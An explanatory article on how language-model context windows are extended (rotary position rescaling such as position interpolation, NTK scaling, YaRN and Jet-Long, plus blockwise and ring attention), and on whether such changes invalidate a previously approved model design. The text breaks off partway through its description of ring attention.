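# Context-window extension methods and whether they alter a vetted model design

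## What limits a model's context window, and what would it mean to vet its design?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Three English words take roughly four tokens. The model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, counting both its input and what it has written. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 of input and up to 128,000 of output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a million tokens would fit ten copies of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

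Context windows used to be far shorter. LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens. Training a model on long texts from the start is expensive (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023, *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*), so developers often train on shorter texts first and lengthen the window afterwards. The window before the extension is called the native window. If someone examined and approved the model's design before the extension, the change raises the question of whether that approval still holds.

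The question comes up often because context windows have grown fast. Using data through June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of tenfold to fiftyfold. Flagship models have not kept that pace. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a two-million-token window in May 2024, while a model Google launched in November 2026 has a one-million-token window, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

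### Attention and its cost

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). A stack of layers then transforms these vectors to produce a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that govern the transformations are called weights, and LLaMA 7B has seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. After training, they stay fixed while people use the model.

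Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the type of network that LLaMA and most of its successors use. Its central operation is attention, through which information passes from one token's vector to another's. Three matrices of weights turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of Q, K and V, and d for the width of a query or key:

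Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so no token can draw on text that comes after it. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own weights. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads per layer, each of width 128.

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of n tokens needs n × n scores. Vaswani and colleagues put the computation per layer at the order of n²·d, where d is the number of entries in a token's vector, so doubling the text quadruples the work. At 2,048 tokens a head has about 4.2 million scores (the mask discards nearly half of them), and at a million tokens it has a trillion. This hardly mattered in 2017, because the first Transformers translated single sentences, and attention took less computation than the older recurrent networks when n was smaller than d.

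The formula sets no maximum length. The model applies the same matrices to every token, so their shapes don't depend on the length of the text. With enough memory, a Transformer can process a text longer than any it was trained on and produce an output. The quality of that output depends first on how the model represents the order of tokens.

### Rotary position embedding

Attention on its own ignores order, so the weighted average stays the same if the earlier tokens' vectors change places. Vaswani and colleagues fixed this by adding sine and cosine waves to the token vectors. They preferred waves to a learned table of positions partly because waves might let a model handle sequences longer than those in its training. Most open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) now use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead, according to *Jet-Long* (2026), a paper on extending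 their windows. Su, Lu and colleagues introduced RoPE in *RoFormer* (2021).

RoPE takes the d numbers of a query or key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position m it turns pair j through the angle m·θ_j, where

θ_j = base^(−2j/d), for j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

and the base is a constant, originally 10,000. The values stay as they are.

The point of the rotation is that scores end up depending only on how far apart two tokens are. Take pair j of a query at position m and pair j of a key at position n, and write them as complex numbers q and k. Turning an arrow through an angle then means multiplying by e^(i·angle), and the dot product of two arrows is the real part of one times the conjugate of the other. The pair's contribution to the score is

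Re[ q·e^(imθ_j) · conj(k·e^(inθ_j)) ] = Re[ q·conj(k)·e^(i(m−n)θ_j) ]

The attention score depends on the positions m and n only through their difference, m − n. Moving a whole passage a thousand tokens later in the text does not change the scores within it, because the query and key vectors both rotate by the same extra amount.

In LLaMA 7B, for example, each head has a width of 128 (so 64 pairs), the base is 10,000 and the native window is 2,048 tokens. The fastest pair (θ_0 = 1) turns one radian per token, about 57 degrees, and makes about 326 turns within the window. The slowest pair (θ_63 = 10,000^(−126/128), or about 0.000115) turns only 0.24 radians over the window, about 14 degrees, and would need about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), gives a formula that, expressed in pairs, puts the number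 completing a circle during training on texts of length T at (d/2)·log_base(T/2π), rounded up. For LLaMA 7B, this is 41 of the 64 pairs, so the other 23 do not complete a circle during training.

When the same model runs on 32,768 tokens, the fast pairs only repeat angles that occurred many times in training. The slowest pair turns through up to 217 degrees, though in training it never got past 14. The cosine of its angle, which stayed above 0.97 throughout training, falls as low as −1. *Beyond Real* (2025) explains that a pair in ordinary RoPE has to complete a full period in training for the model to be exposed to the whole range of sine and cosine values.

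### Three limits on the window

A model's predictions get abruptly worse when a text runs past the positions it was trained on. Chen and colleagues measured this in LLaMA 7B using perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, comparable to that of an untrained model. The model also failed to use nearby text. Chen and colleagues report that it got a question at position 3,000 wrong even when the evidence was at position 2,900.

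Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a head's score, as a function of distance, is a sum of waves, and training keeps that sum small only over the distances that occur in training. They fitted such sums to random points roughly between −1 and 1 for distances up to 2,048. Almost every fitted curve reached extreme values outside that range, and the one they plotted passed 8,000. Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among tokens, so a few enormous scores for distant tokens would leave almost none for the evidence a hundred tokens back. Su and colleagues had derived a bound under which scores shrink with distance, but Chen and colleagues found it too loose to rule out such large scores. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey in Chinese, likewise notes that each pair's contribution oscillates with distance rather than steadily fading.

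The remedies rescale the rotary encoding so that a longer text produces mostly familiar angles. The simplest, position interpolation, divides every position by a fixed factor. These methods extend the limit but don't remove it. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) points out that any scheme that gives each token its own index will eventually run out of indices. *Jet-Long* also identifies a problem unrelated to angles, which is that softmax spreads attention more thinly as the number of keys grows, so irrelevant tokens take up more of the total. *Position Encoding in Transformers* cautions against treating the full-circle formula as a hard ceiling, because the experiments behind it mainly used LLaMA 2 and usable length also depends on the training data and on what individual heads do.

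Memory and computation set a second limit. Besides computing the n² scores, a model stores keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In LLaMA 7B, every token adds 8,192 numbers to the cache in every layer. At a million tokens, a single layer's cache would hold 8.2 billion numbers, which is more than the number of weights in the whole model. These demands affect which context windows companies offer and what they charge. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. OpenAI doubles the input price of a whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens.

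Blockwise attention and ring attention address the memory problem by computing the ordinary attention scores piece by piece, on one device or on several. Sparse attention skips most of the token pairs. In *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Subquadratic claims that its own sparse-attention model has a window of 4 million tokens and uses the same computation per token at any length.

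The third limit is lack of training on long texts. Even if a model has familiar angles and enough memory, its weights may never have been trained to link page 1 to page 400. Long-context fine-tuning, which is further training on longer inputs, addresses this, but Liu and colleagues note that suitable texts are limited in both quantity and quality. Fine-tuning also works badly on its own. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA on longer texts without changing how it encoded positions, its effective window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 batches. Most practical extensions therefore combine methods.

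A model's nominal window can also be longer than the input it can use well. Liu and colleagues distinguish "weak" extrapolation, where perplexity stays low on longer texts, from "strong" extrapolation, where the model can still do its tasks on them. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which models fall to 80% accuracy, averaged over a test of story comprehension and a test of retrieval. Llama 4 Scout, with a nominal window of 10 million tokens, fell to 80% at 464 tokens. Too little training on long texts is a likely cause, but the measurement can't separate it from other causes. The best model in the data, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached about 877,000 tokens. That estimate relies on extrapolating beyond the story test, which stops at 192,000 tokens. On a harder setting of the retrieval test, the same model stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Newer models probably do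 better. According to Google figures relayed by NDTV Profit, Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over 256,000 to one million tokens.

### What vetting a design involves

Suppose a developer submits a written model design to an examiner, such as a regulator, a standards body or an internal safety team. The examiner studies the description, looks at tests of one or more models built to it, and approves the design. Later models that match the description may then go ahead without a full examination of their own. Type approval for cars works roughly this way. The process saves work only if the description is exact enough for someone to tell whether a new model matches it.

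Google DeepMind's *Model cards* collects "structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated each of its models. These cards inform the public but don't constrain how later models are built. A vetted design would need a document that later models must follow, either a detailed description of one design or, as in one proposal, a list of approved methods.

What should go into the document? A change to a model can touch four things, and LLaMA 7B again supplies examples.

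| What changes | Meaning | In LLaMA 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | The steps that turn tokens into predictions, and the shapes of the parts | Softmax attention over all earlier tokens, with heads of width 128 |
| Constants | Fixed numbers that the developer picks and training leaves alone | RoPE base of 10,000 |
| Weights | Numbers that training sets | About seven billion of them |
| Inputs allowed | What the model may receive | Texts of up to 2,048 tokens |

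Every extension changes the last row, by definition. Sparse attention also alters the operations, rescaled RoPE alters a constant or the positions that go into the rotation, and fine-tuning alters the weights. People agree that "architecture" covers the operations and shapes, but not on whether it includes the constants. Chen and colleagues write that position interpolation does not "modify the model architecture in any way", which is correct if constants are excluded. However, the extended model would no longer match an approved description that says "RoPE with base 10,000, positions counted in steps of one".

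Two models with the same architecture can have different weights because they were trained with different recipes, meaning the data, sequence lengths, schedule and stages of training. An approval that covers the design but leaves the recipe open has to allow new weights, or it could never apply to a second model. A developer could then present long-context fine-tuning as another stage of the recipe and carry the approval over to a model that accepts a million tokens, nearly 500 times the length of the longest input the examiner tried. Under such an approval, the model would need to be examined again only if a longer window counted as a change to the design.

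## What does rescaling the rotary position encoding change?

Rescaling changes how far the pairs of numbers in each query and key turn at a given position. It adds no weights and leaves nearly all of the model's operations alone, so it is among the smallest edits that can lengthen a context window. In ordinary RoPE, pair j at position m turns through the angle m·θ_j. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, write the main methods in a common form, in which the angle becomes

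g(m)·h(θ_j)

Here g remaps positions and h remaps the rotation speeds. The methods differ in their choice of g and h, and most depend on the scale factor s, the new window length divided by the native one. Extending LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens means s = 16.

### Running longer texts with no change

Direct extrapolation leaves positions and rotation speeds unchanged and runs the model on a longer text. LLaMA 7B collapses at twice its native window, but newer models don't all degrade at the same rate. *Jet-Long* reports scores on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding a number hidden in a long text. Llama 3 8B scored 91.5% at its native window of 8,192 tokens and 0.03% at twice that length. The post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 77.6% at its native 32,768 tokens, 61.2% at twice that length and 3.0% at four times.

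Such a collapse isn't inevitable just because an attention score is made up of waves. When Chen and colleagues repeated their curve fit with a penalty on large coefficients, the values outside the training range could stay about as small as those inside it. However, they knew of no language model trained with such a penalty.

*LeRoPE* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, one band of frequencies dominates the effect of position on attention scores. The band's period is about 2.2 times the training length. Its contribution is negative or close to zero at every distance that occurs in training but becomes positive at longer distances, so position starts to favour distant tokens past the window.

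### Position interpolation

Position interpolation (PI) keeps the speeds and divides every position by s:

g(m) = m/s,  h(θ_j) = θ_j

With s = 16, token 32,000 gets position 2,000, which is within the range LLaMA 7B was trained on. RoPE accepts fractions, so token 32,001 gets position 2,000.0625. Dividing positions by s has the same effect as dividing every rotation speed by s, so the fastest pair now turns 3.6 degrees per token instead of 57. In an equation in its related-work section, *YaRN* misprints the rule as s·m, which would push positions further out of range, but its appendix has the correct form.

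The model never trained on fractional positions, so there has to be some reason to expect sensible scores there. Chen and colleagues supply a bound. Let a(x) be a head's score at distance x, and let C be the size of the largest coefficient in its sum of waves. Training has made the scores well behaved at whole distances. Between two neighbouring whole distances x₁ and x₂, a(x) strays from the straight line joining their scores by at most

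d·C·(x − x₁)(x₂ − x) / (8 ln base)

The product (x − x₁)(x₂ − x) is at most 1/4, which it reaches halfway between x₁ and x₂. With a base of 10,000, the upper bound is d·C/294.7, or about 0.43·C when d = 128. The older bound from Su and colleagues, which covers any distance, is at least 2d·C, about 600 times as large. Both are upper bounds, and actual scores may be far below either.

The straight line also suggests a drawback. The score now takes sixteen steps to change as much as it used to in one, so the model has less information for distinguishing neighbouring tokens. Peng and colleagues found that the bound poorly predicts how models behave after interpolation, and they put PI's practical limit at roughly s = 8 even with fine-tuning.

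Chen and colleagues tested position interpolation (PI) in 2023 on PG19, a collection of books. With interpolation alone, LLaMA 7B performed poorly, with a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 1,000 steps of further training, the version extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 6.77 at that length and 7.23 at 2,048 tokens, compared with 7.20 for the original model at 2,048. Fine-tuning was also far more effective with interpolation than without it. After 200 steps, the model could recall a five-digit number across the whole 32,768-token window, though the test required only a 20% success rate at each distance.

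Other results from the same experiments were worse. On Proof-pile, a set of mathematical texts, perplexity for the 32,768-token version rose from 2.24 at 16,384 tokens to 2.48 at full length, when more context should have lowered it. Accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, fell from 76.1% to 64.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which compressed positions would make harder. Training data may explain part of the loss. Two versions extended to 8,192 tokens differed only in the texts used for further training, and they scored 73.2% and 75.5% on BoolQ.

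### Slowing some pairs more than others

PI slows every pair equally, although only the slow pairs need it. The fast pairs do most to distinguish neighboring tokens. In 2023, a developer who posts as bloc97 proposed "NTK-aware" scaling on Reddit to avoid slowing the fast pairs. The name refers to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how networks learn. Earlier work using this theory found that networks struggle to learn fine detail from inputs that lack high-frequency components.

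NTK-aware scaling leaves positions alone and raises the base:

base′ = base · s^(d/(d−2))

Raising the base makes pair j turn s^(2j/(d−2)) times more slowly. The fastest pair (j = 0) keeps its original speed, and the slowest (j = d/2 − 1) slows by a factor of exactly s. With d = 128 and s = 16, the base rises from 10,000 to about 167,000, and pair 32, in the middle, slows about fourfold.

The pairs in between don't slow down quite enough. In LLaMA 7B, pair 55 turned through at most 43 degrees in training, but with s = 16 it reaches 61 degrees by the end of a 32,768-token text. The usable window is therefore shorter than s times the trained length. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B with s = 4 and no further training. Its perplexity on Proof-pile was 3.84 at 4,096 tokens but above 10 at 8,192, the length s = 4 should have covered. Developers have to set s higher than the extension they want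 and find a good value by trial.

Some developers raise the base without using the formula, a method called adjusted base frequency. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) credits it to Xiong and colleagues. Code Llama, Meta's 2023 programming model, has a base of 1,000,000, so its slowest pair would need about 5 million tokens to complete a circle, compared with 54,000 at the original base. Peng and colleagues list its fine-tuning length as 16,000 tokens, yet the 7B version retrieved hidden numbers from texts of up to 112,000 tokens with an average accuracy of 94.3%.

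A model can have a high rotary base without having been extended. Llama 3 8B has a base of 500,000 with its native window of 8,192 tokens, and its performance still collapsed at twice that length. An examiner who found a base of 500,000 would need the model's history to know whether it was part of the original design.

### NTK-by-parts and YaRN

NTK-by-parts treats each pair according to how many turns it makes within the native window L:

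r_j = L·θ_j / 2π

A pair with r_j below a threshold α slows by the full factor s, as in PI. A pair with r_j above a second threshold β keeps its speed. Between the thresholds, the new speed is a blend:

h(θ_j) = (1 − γ)·θ_j/s + γ·θ_j, where γ = (r_j − α)/(β − α)

Peng and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 32 for the Llama family. The lower threshold, α, separates the pairs that complete a full rotation in training from those that don't. *MrRoPE* (2026) describes the incomplete pairs as the main source of errors on longer texts.

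Llama 2 7B has heads of width 128, a base of 10,000 and a native window of 4,096 tokens. Extending that window to 131,072 tokens (s = 32) has the following effect on the 64 pairs in each head.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Turns within 4,096 tokens | New speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 20 | 21 | 652 down to 37 | Same as before |
| 21 to 45 | 25 | 32 down to 1 | Blend of the old speed and 1/32 of it |
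| 46 to 63 | 18 | 0.87 down to 0.08 | 1/32 of the old speed |

YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", combines NTK-by-parts with an attention temperature t, which changes the calculation inside the softmax:

softmax(q·k / (t√d)), with √(1/t) = 0.1·ln(s) + 1

For s = 32, √(1/t) is about 1.347. Its square is 1.81, so the model multiplies every attention score by 1.81 before the softmax. This concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens, which counteracts softmax's tendency to spread attention thinly over a long text. If two keys' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one originally gets about 7 times as much attention as the other, and about 38 times as much after the change. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula, without deriving it, to the values that gave the lowest perplexity in LLaMA models of four sizes. They then found that it also worked fairly well for Llama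 2.

Software can apply the temperature by multiplying the stored table of sines and cosines by 1.347. Queries and keys are both multiplied by values from this table, so their dot product grows by a factor of 1.81. Peng and colleagues write that YaRN can "effectively alter the attention mechanism without modifying its code". An examiner who compared only the source code of the two versions would find no difference in the attention step, because the change would be in the table or in the settings that generate it.

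After 600 steps of training with YaRN on texts of 65,536 tokens, Llama 2 7B reached a perplexity of 2.37 on Proof-pile at 131,072 tokens, slightly better than its 2.45 at 65,536. YaRN then came into wide use. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as the method behind DeepSeek-V3's 128,000-token window, and lists both a raised base and YaRN for Llama 3.1.

### Searching for the scale factors

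YaRN's thresholds are rules of thumb, so later methods search for better factors automatically. LongRoPE (2024) searches for a separate factor s_j, between 1 and s, for each pair, and for the number τ of opening tokens that keep their original rotation. From token τ onwards, pair j rotates by m·θ_j/s_j at position m. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* points out that PI is the special case in which every s_j equals s and τ is zero, and that uneven factors can reproduce the pattern of NTK-aware scaling or YaRN.

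When the opening tokens keep their original angles and later tokens get rescaled ones, the score between an opening token and a later one no longer depends only on the distance between them. A design document that described the encoding as purely relative would no longer be accurate.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024) decided separately for each pair of dimensions whether to interpolate or leave it alone. They observed that interpolation can itself create unfamiliar angles, because whole-number positions put a pair at particular points on the circle and fractional positions can fall between those points. They divided the circle into 360 intervals and counted how often each pair fell into each interval during training. They then compared that distribution with the one each option would produce, and chose the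 option that changed it less.

After fine-tuning, a Llama 2 7B extended fourfold this way averaged 30.12 on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, compared with 28.87 for PI and 28.65 for YaRN. The gain is small, but it suggests that the best treatment differs between pairs. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports a larger advantage over YaRN from learning the factors on as few as 100 examples with the rest of the model frozen.

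### What happens to a ten-token prompt

A fixed rescaling applies at every length, including lengths the model could already handle. Suppose a user sends ten tokens to a Llama 2 model extended 32-fold. The first and last tokens are nine positions apart. Under PI, the angle between them in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions drops from 516 degrees to 16. Under YaRN, that pair keeps its angle and no pair's angle changes by more than about 6 degrees, but the model still multiplies every attention score by 1.81. Either method changes the first layer's output, and the change carries through the later layers. The model therefore assigns different probabilities to the eleventh token, even though its weights are the same and the prompt uses a tiny part of the native window.

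Peng and colleagues measured this effect with LLaMA 7B on Proof-pile. The table gives perplexity at 2,048 tokens of context, the model's native window. The original model scored 4.05.

| Fixed method | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 | s = 16 | s = 16 after 400 training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PI | 4.36 | 7.09 | above 10 | above 100 | 5.70 |
| NTK-aware | 4.08 | 4.27 | 4.64 | 5.23 | 4.39 |
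| NTK-by-parts | 4.12 | 4.39 | 4.98 | 6.04 | 4.14 |
| YaRN | 4.07 | 4.19 | 4.37 | 4.61 | 4.19 |

Every method made the model worse at its original length, and the damage grew with s. Without training, NTK-by-parts did worse here than the older NTK-aware method, and YaRN's advantage came from the temperature. The temperature helped even at 2,048 tokens, where there are no extra tokens for attention to spread over, so it probably also compensates for some distortion that the rescaling causes.

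Further training repairs much of the damage, but not always all of it. LLaMA 7B, extended 16-fold with YaRN and fine-tuned, scored 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, against 77.8% originally. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it fell from 35.7% to 30.0%. The PI version scored 25.9%, barely above guessing. Llama 2 7B lost less, falling from 43.8% to 41.7% on MMLU after a 32-fold extension. The extended models still lost some accuracy relative to the originals, although the claim by Peng and colleagues that YaRN replaces PI "with no downsides" may hold relative to PI. These scores reflect both the rescaling and the new weights, and Peng and colleagues note that their training texts were very different from LLaMA's original data.

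*Jet-Long* separates the two effects by comparing methods on newer models with no further training. With fixed YaRN, Llama 3 8B's RULER score fell from 93.4% to 77.1% at 4,096 tokens, half its native window, and from 91.5% to 63.4% at 8,192. The losses vary widely between models. The post-trained Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% with YaRN and 84.6% without it at 4,096 tokens. With YaRN, it gained two points at 8,192 and lost seven at 16,384. YaRN was a competing baseline in these experiments, with one configuration per model at all lengths, so better tuning might narrow the gaps. But the direction of the effect agrees with what YaRN's developers found in LLaMA.

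A fixed rescaling therefore affects an earlier approval even if nobody uses the longer window. The extended model performs different calculations on the same short inputs that the examiner tested. The results may be nearly identical, as they were for Qwen3-8B at 4,096 tokens, but someone has to rerun the tests to find out.

Someone other than the developer may also make the change. Hugging Face's widely used software for running open-weight models applies YaRN through a few configuration settings, including the type of rescaling and the factor. *Jet-Long* calls extension without fine-tuning the dominant way to deploy open-weight models at long lengths, since one released model has to serve many uses. A user can therefore download exactly the weights that were approved and, by changing the settings, run a different function.

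### Rescaling only when the text is long

Dynamic scaling avoids the change on short inputs by making s depend on the current length n:

s = max(1, n/L)

Up to the native window L, s is 1 and the model runs exactly as before. At 6,144 tokens, a model with a native window of 4,096 uses s = 1.5. A Reddit user called emozilla introduced dynamic scaling in 2023 with NTK-aware scaling, but it also works with PI and YaRN. In the LLaMA 7B experiment above, the dynamic version of every method had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens, the same as the original model. At the full 32,768 tokens, dynamic and fixed YaRN both had a perplexity of 3.45.

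Jet-Long, a 2026 method from researchers at NVIDIA, also adapts to the current length but regroups positions instead of slowing pairs. Each token attends to the 2,048 or so tokens before it with ordinary RoPE. For tokens further back, the method replaces position x with x/G, rounded down, where

G = max(1, ⌈n/L⌉)

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a text of 100,000 tokens and a native window of 32,768, n/L is 3.05, so G = 4. Positions 99,996 to 99,999 then all become 24,999. The tokens keep their separate keys and values, but the encoding no longer records their order when a distant token attends to them. Within the native window G is 1 and positions stay as they are.

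In *Jet-Long*'s experiments, scores inside the native window differed from those of the unextended models by at most about 0.2 points, which the paper attributes to implementation. The contrast with YaRN, which uses a fixed factor, was clearest on a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a native window of 256K (262,144) tokens. At that length, the unextended model and Jet-Long both scored 74.7% on RULER, while YaRN scored 62.2%. At four times that length, the unextended model scored 26.8%, YaRN 57.7% and Jet-Long 64.0%.

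On long inputs, Jet-Long changes the model's operations more than YaRN does. It splits the attention rule into a near part and a far part, then computes three attention results and combines them. The split is essential, since removing the protected near part reduced RULER scores to between 1% and 5%. An approval limited to inputs within the native window could more easily remain valid with Jet-Long than with a fixed YaRN factor, even though Jet-Long would look like the bigger design change in a written description.

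Methods that adapt to length complicate caching when the model writes a long answer. As s or G grows, the rotation of every earlier token changes, but the cache already holds keys and values for those tokens. Peng and colleagues recommend storing keys before rotation, so that the software can apply the current angles each time. This corrects the angles, but the cached keys and values in every layer above the first still depend on the old factor, because the model computed them from attention results that used it.

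*Jet-Long* measures the remaining error when G goes from 3 to 4. The largest difference in raw output scores between retaining the cache and recomputing everything rose from 0.17 to 0.88, though both gave the same most likely next token in all five steps tested after the change. Answers that crossed such a boundary scored 0.74 points lower on average than comparable answers that didn't, with a 95% interval from 1.83 lower to 0.35 higher. The effect looks small, but the same text can produce slightly different outputs depending on whether it was processed all at once or built up token by token. A safety test that submits a finished transcript therefore wouldn't exactly reproduce the conversation that generated it.

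### How far rescaling can go without training

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared YaRN without further training with cutting off the start of the text so that the rest fitted the native window. On texts up to twice the native length, both methods kept perplexity steady but failed to retrieve information far from the end. Perplexity does not reflect this failure because most words are predictable from the text just before them.

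In Gelberg and colleagues' explanation, heads that attend by position, for example to the previous token, mostly use the fast pairs, while heads that search for matching content mostly use the slow pairs. Every rescaling method has to slow the slow pairs further to keep their angles within the range seen in training. With s = 32, a token 40,000 positions back has the slow-pair angles of a token 1,250 positions back, but under YaRN its fastest pairs still have the angles for 40,000, a combination the model never trained on. Gelberg and colleagues conclude that rescaling inevitably shifts the attention of content-matching heads, most of all at long distances, and they propose removing the position encoding after training instead.

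The comparison with cropping doesn't hold for every model. In three tests in *Jet-Long*, Qwen3-8B-Base had to find a single hidden item in 65,536 tokens, twice its native window. With untrained YaRN, it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. A model that ignored the first half of the text would have found only about half of the items if they were spread evenly. On a harder test with many similar distractors, YaRN scored 7.2%, below the unextended model's 12.4%, while the Jet-Long method scored 70.8%. Untrained rescaling evidently can give some models access to distant text, but it makes similar candidates harder to tell apart.

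Performance also declines as the extension grows. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) limits its tests without fine-tuning to four times the training length, because methods that skip fine-tuning generally get worse beyond that point. The decline began sooner on Llama 3 8B, where Jet-Long's RULER score fell from 91.4% at the native length to 87.0% at twice that length, 73.2% at four times and 43.9% at sixteen times.

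*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding YaRN to a model without further training raised its weakest result from 5.6 to 11.4 but lowered its strongest from 46.5 to 31.9, and its average fell from 26.3 to 24.4. A version trained with YaRN averaged 59.3, though some of that gain may have come from training on the tasks rather than from adapting to the rescaled rotary angles.

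RoPE may also impose its own limit. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) studies two ways a head can fail on a long text. A change of distance alone can reverse which of two keys scores higher, so that an irrelevant word outscores a relevant one. Or the score can change so little from one position to the next that the head can't tell neighbouring tokens apart. Both failures depend on the fast pairs. Over long distances, their combined contribution fluctuates almost like random noise, which causes the reversals. But the slow pairs barely change between neighbours, so a head without strong fast pairs can't determine exact order.

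From this, the three researchers derive a maximum length for any given comparison between two keys, beyond which at least one of the failures must exceed a chosen tolerance. The result depends on several technical conditions and applies to a single comparison in a single head. A model has hundreds of heads that can specialise, so the result doesn't give a maximum window for a whole model.

It did suggest a remedy, strengthening or weakening the fast pairs in selected heads depending on the task. Without any training, this improved results in 31 of 49 test settings on Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 of 49 on Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 25. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the best one for each setting. They attributed the errors in reasoning tasks mostly to reversed preferences, and those in retrieval among many keys mostly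 to blurred positions. The two problems need opposite adjustments, so a single rescaling chosen in advance is unlikely to suit both.

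## Does blockwise or ring attention change the model at all?

Blockwise attention and ring attention leave the model mathematically unchanged because they compute the same formula in a different order. In practice, rounding makes the results differ slightly. The reordering avoids storing all the attention scores at once. For a million-token text, one head's trillion scores take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, while a GPU, the processor that runs most large models, typically has less than 100 gigabytes of memory. Rescaling positions keeps the position angles familiar to the model on a long text, but it doesn't supply the memory to process that text.

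### Computing softmax in pieces

Softmax is hard to compute in pieces. A token's share of attention is e^x, where x is its score, divided by the sum of e^x over all tokens, so no share is final until every score is known. Software also subtracts the largest score from every score first, because e^x overflows the computer's number format when x is large. This leaves the shares unchanged, since the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, but it seems to require a separate pass through the scores to find the largest.

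Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, showed that a single pass can find both the maximum and the sum. The software keeps a running maximum m and a running sum d, and corrects d whenever a larger score turns up. Blockwise attention adds a running output o, which accumulates the weighted values. When a block of scores x_j with values v_j arrives, the updates are

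m′ = max(m, largest x_j)

d′ = d·e^(m−m′) + Σ e^(x_j−m′)

o′ = o·e^(m−m′) + Σ e^(x_j−m′)·v_j

Before the update, every term in d and o contains a factor e^(−m). Multiplying by e^(m−m′) replaces it with e^(−m′), the factor each term would have had if the software had used the new maximum m′ from the start. After the last block, o/d is the attention output.

For example, four tokens might have scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3 and, for simplicity, single-number values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first block holds the first two tokens.

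| Stage | m | d | o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first block | 2 | e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368 | 10e⁻¹ + 20 = 23.679 |
| Rescaled by e^(2−4) = 0.135 | 4 | 0.185 | 3.205 |
| After the second block | 4 | 0.185 + 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.553 | 3.205 + 30 + 40e⁻¹ = 47.920 |

The output is 47.920/1.553 = 30.86. Ordinary softmax over all four scores at once gives (10e + 20e² + 30e⁴ + 40e³)/(e + e² + e⁴ + e³), which is also 30.86. Starting with the second block gives the same d and o. Milakov and Gimelshein note that their rule for merging partial results works in any order and grouping.

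A block of 1,000 queries and 1,000 keys has a million scores, which take 2 megabytes, and the next block can overwrite them. Between blocks, the software keeps only m, d and o for each query, which is 130 numbers in a head of width 128. The memory for attention therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The computation grows with the square, because the model still scores every pair.

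The best-known software of this kind is FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (Golden, Hsia and colleagues, 2024), FlashAttention uses blocks small enough to fit in a GPU's fast on-chip memory, which also saves time. During training, it recomputes scores when it needs them again instead of storing them.

### Passing blocks round a ring

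Blockwise attention on one device still runs out of memory if the text is long enough. Each layer's attention uses the previous layer's output for the whole text, so the device has to store that output. In LLaMA 7B, the output takes up 8.2 gigabytes per layer at a million tokens, or about 262 gigabytes if training keeps the outputs of all 32 layers.

Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, divide the text among several devices. With a million tokens and eight devices, each layer works as follows:

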